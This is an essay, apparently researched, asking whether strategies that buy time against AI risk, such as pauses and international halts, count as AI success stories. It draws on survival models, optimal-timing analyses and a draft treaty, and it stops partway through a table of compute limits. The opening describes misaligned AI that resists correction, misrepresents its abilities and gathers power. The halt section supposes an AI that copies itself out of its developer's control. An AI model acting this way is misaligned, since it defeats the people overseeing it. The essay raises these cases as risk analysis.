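# Do strategies that buy time count as AI success stories or only as preconditions for one?

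## The 2019 list of AI success stories and what a success story must contain

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns superintelligent AI, which nobody has built yet. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, calls an AI superintelligent if it is far better than any human expert at basically every mental task where that is possible. The worry is that people may not be able to make such a system do what they want. Developers train modern AI on data instead of writing out its aims by hand, so they cannot just look up what it is trying to do. Power is useful for almost any aim, so a capable system with slightly wrong aims has a reason to resist correction, misrepresent its abilities and gather resources that nobody meant it to have. If humans and better-behaved AIs fail to put this right, rogue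 systems could end up holding most of the power on Earth, which Carlsmith calls a loss of control scenario. People in the field use "the alignment problem" to mean, roughly, the problem of avoiding that scenario while still getting the good that such systems could do.

Researchers disagree about how hard alignment is. Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current strategies will be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, and the lower figure assumes no further progress on alignment. The article itself is gloomier and says some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Even 5–8% is an enormous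 risk for a technology, so what would count as coming through safely still matters if the optimists are right.

Many proposals for surviving advanced AI make no progress on the alignment problem, at least at first. Governments could agree to stop the most advanced development for some years, or a company could hold back its next model, but neither step alone would show anyone how to build a superintelligence safely. Such time-buying strategies postpone a danger from AI, or lower it for a while, without by themselves removing its cause. Whether they can count as successes depends on how success is defined, and people who work on AI safety have often defined it differently.

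### Five ways for it to go well

In 2019 Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, proposed asking each AI safety researcher for a "success story", a scenario in which their line of research helps bring about a good outcome. He had noticed that researchers describe their long-term goal as "safe and efficient AIs", or something similar, without all meaning the same thing. He credited Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, with first using the phrase "success story" this way. He listed five such stories that he had heard over the years, roughly in the order he came across them.

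The Sovereign Singleton, also called Friendly AI, is an autonomous, superhumanly intelligent system that takes over the world and optimizes it according to some specification of human values. The specification may be indirect, meaning that the designers give the system a way to work out what people value instead of a finished list.

A Pivotal Tool does much less. It is either an oracle, which only answers questions, or a "task AGI", which carries out particular jobs. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.) Operators use the tool for one limited but decisive act, and then it stops and waits for further instructions.

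A Corrigible Contender has no long-term preferences of its own. It acts on the short-term preferences of a person or group, as far as it understands them, and is "corrigible" in that it lets those users correct it. Contenders that serve different users compete with one another, and with unaligned AI if there is any, for resources and ultimately for influence over the future of the universe. The story ends well if the systems under human direction compete successfully, even if none of them wins outright.

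In the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver story, world powers coordinate to limit the development or deployment of AI, giving safety researchers more time to figure out how to build an AGI that is both very safe and highly capable. Meanwhile, relatively safe, limited AI is used to cure diseases and solve pressing scientific problems. This AI need not be the best that anyone could make. Wei Dai thought deploying it in the interim might be politically wise or morally right.

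The last story on the list is the Research Assistant. A project that is ahead of its competitors extends its lead by building AI to help with safety or capabilities research. The assistant could be an oracle, an imitation of a human researcher, or a narrow program that makes money for the project to spend on computing power and staff.

Wei Dai compared the stories along seven dimensions. Four of them bear most directly on delay:

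| Story | Difficulty of the safety problems | Capability lead it needs over other AIs | Tolerates a loss of capability for safety's sake | Assumes strong global coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Singleton | Very high | High | Yes | No |
| Pivotal Tool | Medium | High | Yes | No |
| Corrigible Contender | High | None | No | No |
| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Low | None | Yes | Yes |
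| Research Assistant | Low | Low | Some | No |

The difficulty ratings are his own subjective estimates, and he invited people to dispute them. The column on tolerating a loss of capability concerns a common drawback of precautions, which tend to leave an AI weaker than one that somebody else builds from the same resources without them. A Sovereign Singleton or a Pivotal Tool can tolerate that loss, because its makers start far ahead and then prevent anyone from catching up. Without a lead or a treaty to protect it, a Corrigible Contender would fall behind its competitors if its makers gave up capability for safety.

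Only two stories get a "low" for difficulty, the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver and the Research Assistant, and the reason is partly where Wei Dai stops telling them. A limited AI that cures diseases is not very hard to make safe. The AGI that is "very safe and highly capable" would be very hard, but the researchers in that story are still working on it when the description ends. If one carried the story on to its conclusion, the difficulty would presumably rise to that of whichever more ambitious system they finally built. (More time and better assistants might bring it down again, which is the whole point of the exercise, but that is a claim about the effect of delay and needs its own argument.)

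### The delay already in the list

So the 2019 list already included postponement, though the names of the stories obscure it. Wei Dai named each story after its AI, and one reader found this confusing because "Sovereign Singleton" could mean the AI alone or the AI together with every assumption that makes it a success. The confusion is worst for the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver, where the AI improves people's lives but does little about the danger, which is held off by an agreement among world powers.

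Wei Dai believed that he had got the interim story from Shah, but Shah's version had a different emphasis. In it, people build AI systems that follow human norms, use them as tools to speed up technology and improve decisions, and stay in charge of the overall direction. If they later want an AI that pursues their values without supervision, they can first take time to reflect on what those values are and solve the full alignment problem. Shah had not mentioned strong global coordination, and when Wei Dai asked about it, Shah called it "more of a free variable". Norm-following AI might turn out to sacrifice nothing in competitiveness, in which case the world could manage without very strong coordination, or powerful unaligned AI might turn out to be really easy to build, in which case it could not. The two were describing nearly the same future, but Wei Dai's story depended on an agreement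 to hold back, while Shah thought people might need to hold back a lot or only a little.

Wei Dai himself described the Research Assistant as an incomplete success story, writing that such assistants can help pave the way to one of the other, "more definitive" ones. A few months later he seemed to rate it higher, in comments on *AGIs as collectives* (2020), a post by fellow AI safety researcher Richard Ngo about general AI that takes the form of a population of systems. Wei Dai asked which success story Ngo had in mind, and Ngo answered that he had none in particular. Wei Dai then asked whether by "safer" Ngo meant a better chance of eventually reaching some success story, or only a smaller chance of immediate disaster.

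This question is worth asking of any time-buying strategy, because a measure can make disaster less likely this year without improving the chance of ever reaching a good outcome. Ngo answered that the main arguments that AI is dangerous depend on it having certain properties, such as agency and unbounded goals, so reducing those properties makes it safer. He also expected AGIs to do most safety work, and wanted to stay open to success stories he could not predict. Wei Dai replied that an AGI able to do safety research safely, at a human or superhuman level, "would be a success story in itself", one he had labelled Research Assistant.

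Wei Dai's description of research assistants as both a success in themselves and a road to more definitive successes can be read in two ways. On the weaker reading, he was only reminding Ngo that research assistants have their own entry on the list. On the stronger reading, he meant that the hard part is over once people have machines that do safety work safely and at least as well as humans. The stronger reading is defensible, but only because the 2020 comment describes a much better assistant than the 2019 entry did. The 2019 entry covered a narrow program that earns money for its owners, which nobody would call a success in itself. Even the better assistant has work left to do when the story ends, and somebody has to give it the time to do that work.

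### What a pivotal act leaves undone

The Pivotal Tool looks more final, since its purpose is one decisive act. The idea comes from Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment, where Eliezer Yudkowsky originally called an event pivotal if it would make a large difference a billion years later, for better or worse. Such an event settles a win or a loss, drastically changes the probability of one, or changes the future conditions that will determine it. By late 2021, according to Arbital's *Pivotal act*, researchers used the word only for good events, those that settle a win or make one far more likely.

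Arbital treats "pivotal" as a guarded term, meaning that people should resist stretching it, because with enough ingenuity one can connect almost anything to humanity's survival. A machine that only checks theorems would advance mathematics, which alignment research uses, but it would leave the world in the same danger as before. Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards that holds a few aces, which represent superintelligences. Red aces are good and black aces are fatal. The dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops it. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. A card that improved the odds of drawing a red one by a single percentage point, from 50% to 51%, would be well worth having, but it would not count as pivotal. A card that only made the dealer 1% slower would not matter at all on this scale.

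That seems to count against delay, but most proposals fall somewhere between a 1% slowdown and a permanent stop. Arbital's examples do too. It treats a world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies as a borderline case. It lists preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising as a potential pivotal act, and remarks that in the nice case this would happen "only temporarily", presumably because people would eventually want to build a friendly superintelligence.

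In Arbital's most detailed example, a limited AI that cannot model human minds in any depth builds a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. Its operators upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so each day in the outside world gives the researchers about 27 years. Arbital says this would not save the world, because the researchers would still have to solve the alignment problem and might fail. The upload counts as pivotal because of the time it buys, which would let them do decades or centuries of unrushed work instead of racing to finish.

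In a comment on Wei Dai's list, one reader granted that alignment might take years or decades more after an AI had blocked every hostile superintelligence, but thought the work would then go on in a much safer environment. The reply was that "much" might be too strong. There would now be an extremely powerful AI that takes human commands, many people and governments would want to get hold of it, and the unilateral act of blocking the others would have left geopolitics badly unstable. It would also be unclear what to do next.

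The "reliance on human safety" row in Wei Dai's table covers part of this problem. It shows how far a story depends on people being safe themselves, including in their judgment, and he rates the Pivotal Tool "high". He had written elsewhere that even an AI that does as people ask could give them power faster than their moral development could keep up, or produce philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. One reader objected to the rating because he imagined highly competent and safety-conscious operators who would use the tool to rule out that kind of trouble. That may happen, but a story that depends entirely on the operators being like that does rely heavily on human safety.

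### Tests for a complete story

Wei Dai asked only that a line of research *help* bring about a good outcome, which it can do without being enough to achieve that outcome. Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock, writing in 2024 for the research group Convergence Analysis, set a stricter standard. They borrowed the military notion of a theory of victory, which they regard as related to a success story but distinct from it. A theory of victory consists of an end state, which they call an "endgame", and a strategy for reaching it. An end state is a lasting condition that a strategy aims for, after which the danger needs no further solution.

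Katzke and Bullock want AI governance to reach existential security, a state in which the existential risk from AI is negligible and stays that way forever, or at least until people have had time to plan their future carefully. They argue that existential risk, unlike most risks, can't just be kept low through continual management, because there is no recovering from an existential catastrophe and, given enough time, any risk that is not negligible makes one almost certain. They therefore ask for an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years.

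They require an end state to be safe and to keep humanity's options open, so that people are not stuck forever with a secure but dystopian, or even mediocre, future. They would also like it to leave room for a long period of reflection on what relationship with AI people want. They leave flourishing itself out of the definition.

The strategy must be plausible, which rules out a plan to persuade every major AI company to stop voluntarily at once. It must also tell people what to do. An unforeseen technical barrier might block AI development indefinitely, but nobody can plan to bring that about. Finally, a theory of victory should hold up whether progress is faster or slower and whether the technical problem is easier or harder, so a good one is probably a set of conditionals (in this scenario, pursue that end state by this strategy) rather than a single plan. Katzke and Bullock think that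 an indefinite moratorium on AI development could provide existential security, as could a lasting advantage of defensive over offensive technology, and that nuclear deterrence never has.

Wei Dai's stories meet these tests to different degrees. The Sovereign Singleton most clearly reaches an end state, but it seriously risks closing off options, since an autonomous system that runs the world on a mistaken specification of human values may leave nobody able to revise it. Katzke and Bullock have the same fear about an "AI leviathan", a single well-controlled system with the power to enforce existential security. The Corrigible Contender leaves more options open, but its competition never stops, and it is hard to see when the risk from that competition would become negligible. The Interim Quality-of-Life Improver and the Research Assistant supply a strategy, perhaps even a plausible one, but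 rely on some other story for the end state.

Carlsmith's standard is more forgiving. He begins with two goals, Safety, which means avoiding a loss of control scenario, and Benefits, which means getting access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. He calls an outcome with both victory. If people get Safety but give up the main benefits, he calls the result costly non-failure and says they should accept it if necessary. By this standard, a world that bought time and never built superintelligence would not have failed, even though it would have lost whatever cures and discoveries superintelligence would have brought. Wei Dai might consider that only a limited success. In his exchange with Ngo, he said he was less worried about extinction than about humanity surviving while the values he cares about ended up controlling only a small fraction of the universe.

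Carlsmith's two outcomes do not guarantee everything that Katzke and Bullock want, either. The benefits outcome requires only that some humans be in a position to use superintelligent labour well, not that they do so. He accepts that a totalitarian regime could meet this definition while using its superintelligent AI mainly for bad ends, so a victory in his sense can close off nearly everyone's options. His definition of solving alignment also does not require permanent security from loss of control, and he says that seeking such finality smacks of trying to "grip too hard".

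Carlsmith can be relaxed about what follows victory, because the people who achieved it would have safe, superintelligent help with later dangers. Costly non-failure gives up much of that help. Carlsmith notices the difficulty, remarking that "in a sense, we are currently doing Safety without Benefits". The present fits the bare definition of costly non-failure, because nobody has lost control of a superintelligence and nobody is enjoying the benefits of one, but the threat remains. The obvious candidate for what separates the present from an acceptable ending is whether the situation can last, so it makes sense to call costly non-failure an end state only where it can last.

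Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, uses the word "waystation" for an intermediate goal, a milestone short of an end state that makes the rest of the path easier. His examples include a global pause, AI systems that do alignment research, and a regime in which rival actors restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Each leaves open where to go next, and he says that with a good one, it is clear why the path becomes much easier from there.

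For a time-buying measure, that question is about its exit condition, meaning what must be true before the measure can safely end. The Interim Quality-of-Life Improver has a rough exit condition, which is that researchers know how to build a very safe and highly capable AGI. Katzke and Bullock also allow that humanity might lift a moratorium once it has robust safeguards. Unless a measure can last forever, it needs an exit condition, because without one it only postpones the danger.

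Time-buying strategies could therefore be classified in three ways. They may be complete success stories, because keeping a danger away for long enough is as good as removing it. They may be intermediate goals, valued for the end state they make possible. Or delay may be a condition that every story on the list can meet to a greater or lesser degree, rather than a separate story.

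## How delay changes the probability of catastrophe

The effect of delay on the odds of catastrophe depends on where the danger comes from. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and accumulates for as long as people stay in it. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving into a new condition. Asteroids are a state risk because, unless somebody deflects them, one of a given size is more likely to have hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. AI is perhaps the clearest step risk, according to *State vs. step risk*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum. The danger arises when people begin the transition, and its size generally does not depend on how long the transition takes.

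A state risk is therefore a reason to leave the state quickly, while a step risk by itself doesn't favor hurrying or waiting. Waiting before a dangerous step adds state risk, and it reduces the step risk only if people use the time to make the step safer. The state risks of waiting for superintelligence include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and the misuse of existing AI. Bostrom judged in 2014 that the state risks of the world before AI were low relative to the step risk from AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of one part of Bostrom's book, reports that Kenzi Amodei disagreed, pointing to the "Great Filter", the idea that something stops nearly all life from spreading visibly through space.

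### A model of a single delay

A small model shows how the two kinds of risk trade off. Suppose that people wait D years before building superintelligence, that the hazard rate while they wait (the probability of catastrophe in a given year, if none has happened before) is h, and that the transition carries a risk q when it comes. Then

survival = exp(−hD) × (1 − q)

The first factor is the chance of getting through the wait, and the second is the chance of getting through the transition. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

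| Case | Yearly hazard h | Delay D | Risk q when the transition comes | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.5% | 0 | 30% | 70% |
| Delay, with research that cuts q by 15% a year | 0.5% | 5 years | 13.3% | about 84.5% |
| Delay, with no useful research | 0.5% | 5 years | 30% | about 68.3% |

In both delayed cases, the five-year wait carries about a 2.5% chance of catastrophe. Research more than offsets this by cutting the transition risk by more than half. Without research, the total risk is slightly higher than with no delay.

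Even useful waiting eventually stops being worth it. If research keeps cutting q by 15% a year, the chance of survival peaks at about 90% after a delay of about 14 years. By then q is only about 3%, so another year of research removes less risk than another year of waiting adds. After 50 years the transition is nearly safe, but the chance of survival has fallen to 78% because of the risks built up while waiting. If waiting were more dangerous, with h above roughly 7% a year, this rate of research would not justify any delay.

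A survey of participants in a 2008 conference at Oxford suggests that 0.5% a year is not an absurdly low figure for h. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, used those figures in an older model to estimate how much riskier AI would have to become, by arriving sooner, to cancel the benefit of spending fewer years exposed to other dangers. The 14 points not from AI, spread evenly over the years from 2008 to 2100, come to about 0.16% a year, though the survey figures are guesses and cover only extinction. If h is as low as 0.5%, the argument is mostly about whether anyone will use the time well.

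### Postponing and resolving

In the model above, the delay ends and the transition happens. If the delay instead continues indefinitely, the chance of survival depends on how the yearly hazard changes over time. A constant hazard of 1% a year leaves about a 60% chance of survival after 50 years and about 37% after 100, and the chance eventually approaches zero. If the hazard starts at 1% but falls by a tenth each year, to 0.9% in the second year and 0.81% in the third, the hazards for all years add up to only 10%, and the chance of survival levels off at about 90%.

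The probability of long-run survival stays above zero only if the yearly hazards have a finite sum. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic model of dangerous technology, derives the same condition in continuous time, with the hazard rate added up over all time. This condition draws a fairly clean line between postponing a danger and resolving it. A measure that holds the hazard at a lower but constant level only postpones the catastrophe, however long the measure lasts. Resolving the danger means making the hazard fall fast enough for its total to stay finite.

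Whether a permanent stop could prevent catastrophe depends on the kind of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner first suppose that each level of technology carries its own hazard. If technology then stops at a level where the hazard is above zero, catastrophe eventually becomes certain, even if further progress might have led to safety. They imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly hazard might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the century were replayed enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe. On these assumptions, moving faster through the dangerous levels of technology lowers the total risk, or at worst leaves it unchanged. But the gain can be small. In one of their worked examples, jumping ten years ahead raises the probability of long-run survival from about 65% by only 0.7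 percentage points.

They then suppose that the danger comes from developing new technologies, so that the risk is a step risk. A complete stop is now the safest path, because nobody ever takes the later steps. If each step carries a fixed risk whatever the pace, going faster or slower makes no difference. This is the third row of the table above without the hazard of waiting. In other versions of their model, going faster can either raise or lower the risk.

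An indefinite halt on AI could be an end state if nearly all the danger lies in building superintelligence and the world can reduce its other risks without it. If pandemics and wars keep the risk at a level that only much better technology could reduce, the halt is only a postponement. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case against stagnation is about speeding up or slowing down technology as a whole, and they accept that holding back particular technologies while supporting others may work better. Their case therefore doesn't apply directly to a halt on frontier AI that leaves vaccine research alone.

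The finite-sum criterion is also less informative than it seems. Suppose the hazard is 1% in the first year, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third, and so on. The sum grows without limit, so the probability of survival tends to zero, but the chance of lasting a million years is still about 87%. A hazard that starts at 50% and halves every year meets the criterion but leaves only a 29% chance of surviving indefinitely, so most people would probably prefer the first world even though it fails the criterion.

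Nobody can observe future hazards, either, so nobody can check whether a real policy meets the criterion. Years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the hazard has fallen. Even at a constant hazard of 1% a year, there is a 60% chance of getting through 50 years without one.

Planners may not need permanent safety. Even Katzke and Bullock's standard of existential security requires only centuries or millennia of it. A constant hazard of 0.1% a year gives an expected time to failure of 1,000 years and about a 90% chance of surviving the next century. By the finite-sum test, this only postpones catastrophe. But a century gives people a long time to lower the hazard further, and those alive then will know much more about how to do it. It seems reasonable to call such a delay enough for planning, but not a resolution.

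This leaves open whether the hazard will ever fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", in which a civilization has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. Many people who think that existential risk is high today also think that it will drop to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, found that the case for placing a very high value on reducing existential risk depends mostly on this second belief.

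*High risk, low reward*, a later paper that makes the same argument, starts with a world in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. With a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one, and with a risk of 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand. In this model, if people removed all existential risk for the next N centuries, after which it returned to its old level, they would gain exactly N centuries' worth of value. This gain from pure postponement is large by ordinary standards, but far smaller than the astronomical values that writers on existential risk often have in mind.

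Getting through a dangerous century matters far more if it is a time of perils, after which risk falls. If one century at 20% risk is followed by centuries at 0.1%, Thorstad's formula gives a future worth about 800 centuries instead of four. He argues that the time of perils hypothesis is not well supported. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that people have mostly asserted it without a strong defence, and they try to supply one. They argue that as societies grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they become willing to pay more for safety, and the hazard can rise for a time and then fall. This assumes that policymakers weigh safety against consumption sensibly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that others have found actual policy to be far from this ideal.

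The value of buying time thus depends on whether a safe condition can follow the time of perils. If it can, a few decades of delay may be worth nearly the whole future, provided that they make reaching that condition more likely. Otherwise, the delay is worth only those few decades.

### The cost in ordinary deaths

The survival model counts only catastrophes, but people also die of old age and disease during a delay, and a successful superintelligence might have saved them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) builds a series of models around these deaths. He considers only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

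He starts by assuming that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. He also assumes that a successful launch would hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, and that a failed launch would kill everyone immediately. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, a launch would raise life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the risk of extinction. That holds for any risk below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the optimistic medical assumption. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

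Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk by a constant proportion each year. The best delays in his simplest version, which values every year of life equally, include these:

| Yearly reduction in AI risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
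| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only if the initial risk is very high and progress in reducing it is slow but not negligible. Fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and if there is hardly any progress, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls.

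This is the same trade-off as in the survival model, but each year of delay counts as much more harmful. Putting the earlier numbers (30% initial risk, falling by 15% a year) into the formula in Bostrom's appendix gives a best delay of about five years, compared with about 14 in the survival model. Nearly all of the difference comes from the yearly hazard, h, which is 2.5% in Bostrom's model (an average person's chance of dying) and 0.5% in the survival model (the chance of everybody dying together). Whether these two risks belong on the same scale is a moral question, and it affects the best length of delay more than any fact about AI does.

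Other choices about values also matter a great deal. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the simplest version is to launch at once. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, it drops back to zero, and adding a moderate aversion to gambling with one's lifespan raises it to 4.4 years. Bostrom finds the overall pattern robust, and most of the delays he reports are modest, but a planner facing this initial risk and rate of decline would get very little guidance from the tables.

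Launching at the best time can still be extremely dangerous. In the version with discounting, better lives and risk aversion, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after 8.4 years, when the chance of killing everyone is still about 21%. People who care mainly about future generations would find that indefensible, and Bostrom does not claim otherwise. He leaves the impersonal perspective, which counts people who may or may not come to exist, for later work. He does recall his 2003 finding that, from this perspective, even very long delays could in theory be best if they lower existential risk. He also says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

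One of Bostrom's variations is relevant to Wei Dai's Interim Quality-of-Life Improver, in which limited AI cures diseases while researchers work on safety. Bostrom points out that people would lose far less by waiting if they had effective anti-ageing treatment. If they became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people now alive could still expect to see it. The limited AI would then keep people content during the delay and also remove much of the reason to end it early. However, Bostrom thinks large reductions in mortality are unlikely to come quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach people all over the world.

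He also lists ways a pause on AI could backfire. Some would make the transition risk, q, higher after the delay than before it. For instance, hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, making development explosive once it ends, or the work might move to less scrupulous developers. Others would raise the hazard of waiting by prolonging the world's exposure to dangers that more advanced AI could have helped to reduce. A pause might also never end. People may find a reason to postpone a frightening launch each time the date arrives, and a brief moratorium may become a permanent ban without anyone deciding that it should.

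A fixed date is a poor condition for ending a delay. In one version of the model, researchers periodically test the system, which fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests can identify a terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even so, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, which does better than any delay of fixed length. This works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

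### Why a late year may be worth more than an early one

In Bostrom's more elaborate model, unlike in the discussion so far, how much a year of delay reduces risk depends on when it comes. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once it exists but before anyone deploys it widely, they can study AGI itself and perhaps use it to help with the research. He therefore assumes a burst of progress at that point, with risk falling at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and then 25% a year for another year. Research then slows, and the rate drops to 5% or 10% a year and finally to 2%.

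At those rates, the first 1.3 years of work after AGI becomes available cut the risk by almost half. The same period of earlier work, at 5% a year, would cut it by about 6%. The best pause in the model is therefore short and late. If AGI were available today with an initial risk of 20% or 50%, and later research reduced the risk by 5% a year, the best wait would be 1.3 years. If AGI were five years away and people could bring it forward, the best course would be to build it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But he assumed these rates, so the model's results depend on late research being that productive and give no independent evidence that it is. He also thinks death rates are more likely to rise than fall around the time of AGI, for example because of new bioweapons or a major war, so a year of delay then may also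 mean more deaths than a year of delay earlier.

People who wanted AI to arrive later were already making a similar argument. In 2022 Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez recommended that about 40–60% of alignment researchers work on buying time instead of on alignment itself. They thought about 20% were doing so at the time. Buying time included persuading AI companies that the danger is real and building tests that would lead a company to hold back a dangerous model. They assumed that AGI was probably 5 to 15 years away and that alignment was hard.

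Larsen and colleagues put particular weight on time "at the end", after a test has revealed dangerous behaviour in a nearly finished system and its developer has slowed down. By then there should be more researchers, and they should understand the problem better. They can also see what kind of system they have to align, and they may have AI assistants, which Larsen and colleagues thought could plausibly make a year of research worth 5 to 10 times as much as a year in 2022. Slowing the whole field a little from the outset also gives a larger and better-informed community an extra year, but without the assistants or knowledge of the final design. Either kind of delay helps if alignment depends on work that has to happen in sequence, because hiring more people cannot replace the missing years.

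Some readers doubted that a few hundred safety researchers could do much to slow tens of thousands of people who were advancing AI. The reply was that they need not do much. If 300 people work on alignment, an average one contributes about a third of one percent of the work done each year. That researcher would break even by spending a year on buying time if it delayed dangerous AI by a little over one day. (This assumes that the other 299 use the extra day well, and that the attempt does not backfire.)

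Larsen and colleagues took several other objections seriously. One was that companies that believe they are in a race may refuse to slow down. Larsen and colleagues replied that a shared understanding of the danger, and more trust between companies, could weaken the race. Another objection was that people solve problems by trying to solve them rather than by hoping that somebody else will do it later. They agreed that researchers with promising ideas should stay in technical work, but argued that many others had none even after years of trying.

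Larsen thought the strongest objection was that slowing the most cautious companies could let a less careful one develop advanced AI first. In 2022, he and his colleagues guessed that the leading companies were more than six months ahead of less safety-conscious competitors, though they acknowledged the uncertainty. They were willing to accept some added risk that a less careful company would win, because they thought most of the danger came from nobody having a solution to alignment at all. That position is coherent for someone who thinks alignment is very hard, but the trade looks bad to someone who thinks a careful company would probably solve it.

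The objection also affects when to slow down. *Slowing AI*, a short post about "crunch time" (its term for the period shortly before developers deploy critical models), argues that slowing AI now mostly does not use up the chance to slow it later, since a policy that works now makes similar policies more likely in future. A company's lead over its rivals is the exception. If a company gives up six months of its lead to be cautious today, it will not have those months when it has a dangerous system. A temporary ban on training runs above a fixed size could shrink leads across the industry, because the leaders would have to stop while everyone behind them caught up. Making computing power more expensive would slow all the companies by roughly the same amount, so the leaders would keep their lead.

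## An international halt on frontier AI development

A company or country that slows down alone uses up its lead over its rivals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want a halt that covers every country.

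Scher and colleagues belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that began with technical alignment research and has turned towards policy since 2023. The team thinks that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it soon, and that solving alignment may take decades. People who put the risk much lower will find parts of the plan extreme. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the plan, because societies take strict precautions against far smaller risks, as in the nuclear industry.

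### Building the switch before pressing it

In the team's earlier research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that governments build an "Off Switch" before a halt. This would be the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Governments would locate the large concentrations of AI chips, learn to tell what the chips are doing, and decide in advance who can order a shutdown. Building the Off Switch would not commit anyone to a halt. Barnett and Scher think the political will for a halt does not exist yet, so they mainly ask that humanity keep the option open. They hope that people who worry more about terrorism or war than about misaligned AI will support keeping it open.

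Pressing the switch starts the Halt, which has three stages. The first deals with an emergency, such as an AI that has copied itself beyond its developer's control and is trying to gain power. The world may be able to skip this stage by halting before an emergency happens. The second is a pause of months to years. If the United States had a large enough lead, it could begin this pause alone and negotiate in the meantime, and its sacrifice would show other governments that it took the danger seriously. Otherwise, it would have to stop together with China. The third stage is a worldwide moratorium that lasts for years, decades or even centuries. It could cover training new frontier systems, further training existing ones, and deployment, while work on narrow AI for biology and medicine continues.

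Barnett and Scher do not settle who would run the halt. It might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, and this is one of about 400 research questions they leave to others. They do give a condition for resuming, which is "justified confidence" that advanced AI development will not cause catastrophe. They expect reaching that confidence to take years or decades, because the field does not have even a theoretical roadmap for it.

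They compare the halt with three other scenarios: a US government race to superintelligence, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which rival states threaten to sabotage each other's projects. The halt is the only one they rate as low-risk for loss of control. They also rate its risk of misuse and war as low, and its risk of locking in a bad regime or bad values as medium. Yet in the same table they list "Not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks, along with the difficulty of implementing it and the slow arrival of AI's benefits.

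Barnett and Scher ask what a successful end state would be for each scenario, but for the Halt they largely leave the answer to the future. They mention one candidate, a single international project, modeled on the European physics laboratory CERN, that would develop advanced AI slowly and cautiously. They write that "the first major hurdle is buying the necessary time". Deferring the question makes some sense, since people who have lived through ten years of a moratorium will know more about how to end it than anyone does now. However, Barnett and Scher also count "careful AI development" among the scenario's advantages, so its low rating for loss of control seems to depend partly on a project that nobody has designed.

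### The draft treaty and its terms for ending

In November 2025 the team turned the idea into a draft agreement. The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by unanimous consent, and other countries would join later. A new Coalition Technical Body would track AI chips and inspect how people use them. The main limits are on the number of floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) used to train a model.

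| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval, and inspectors monitor it |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Any training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
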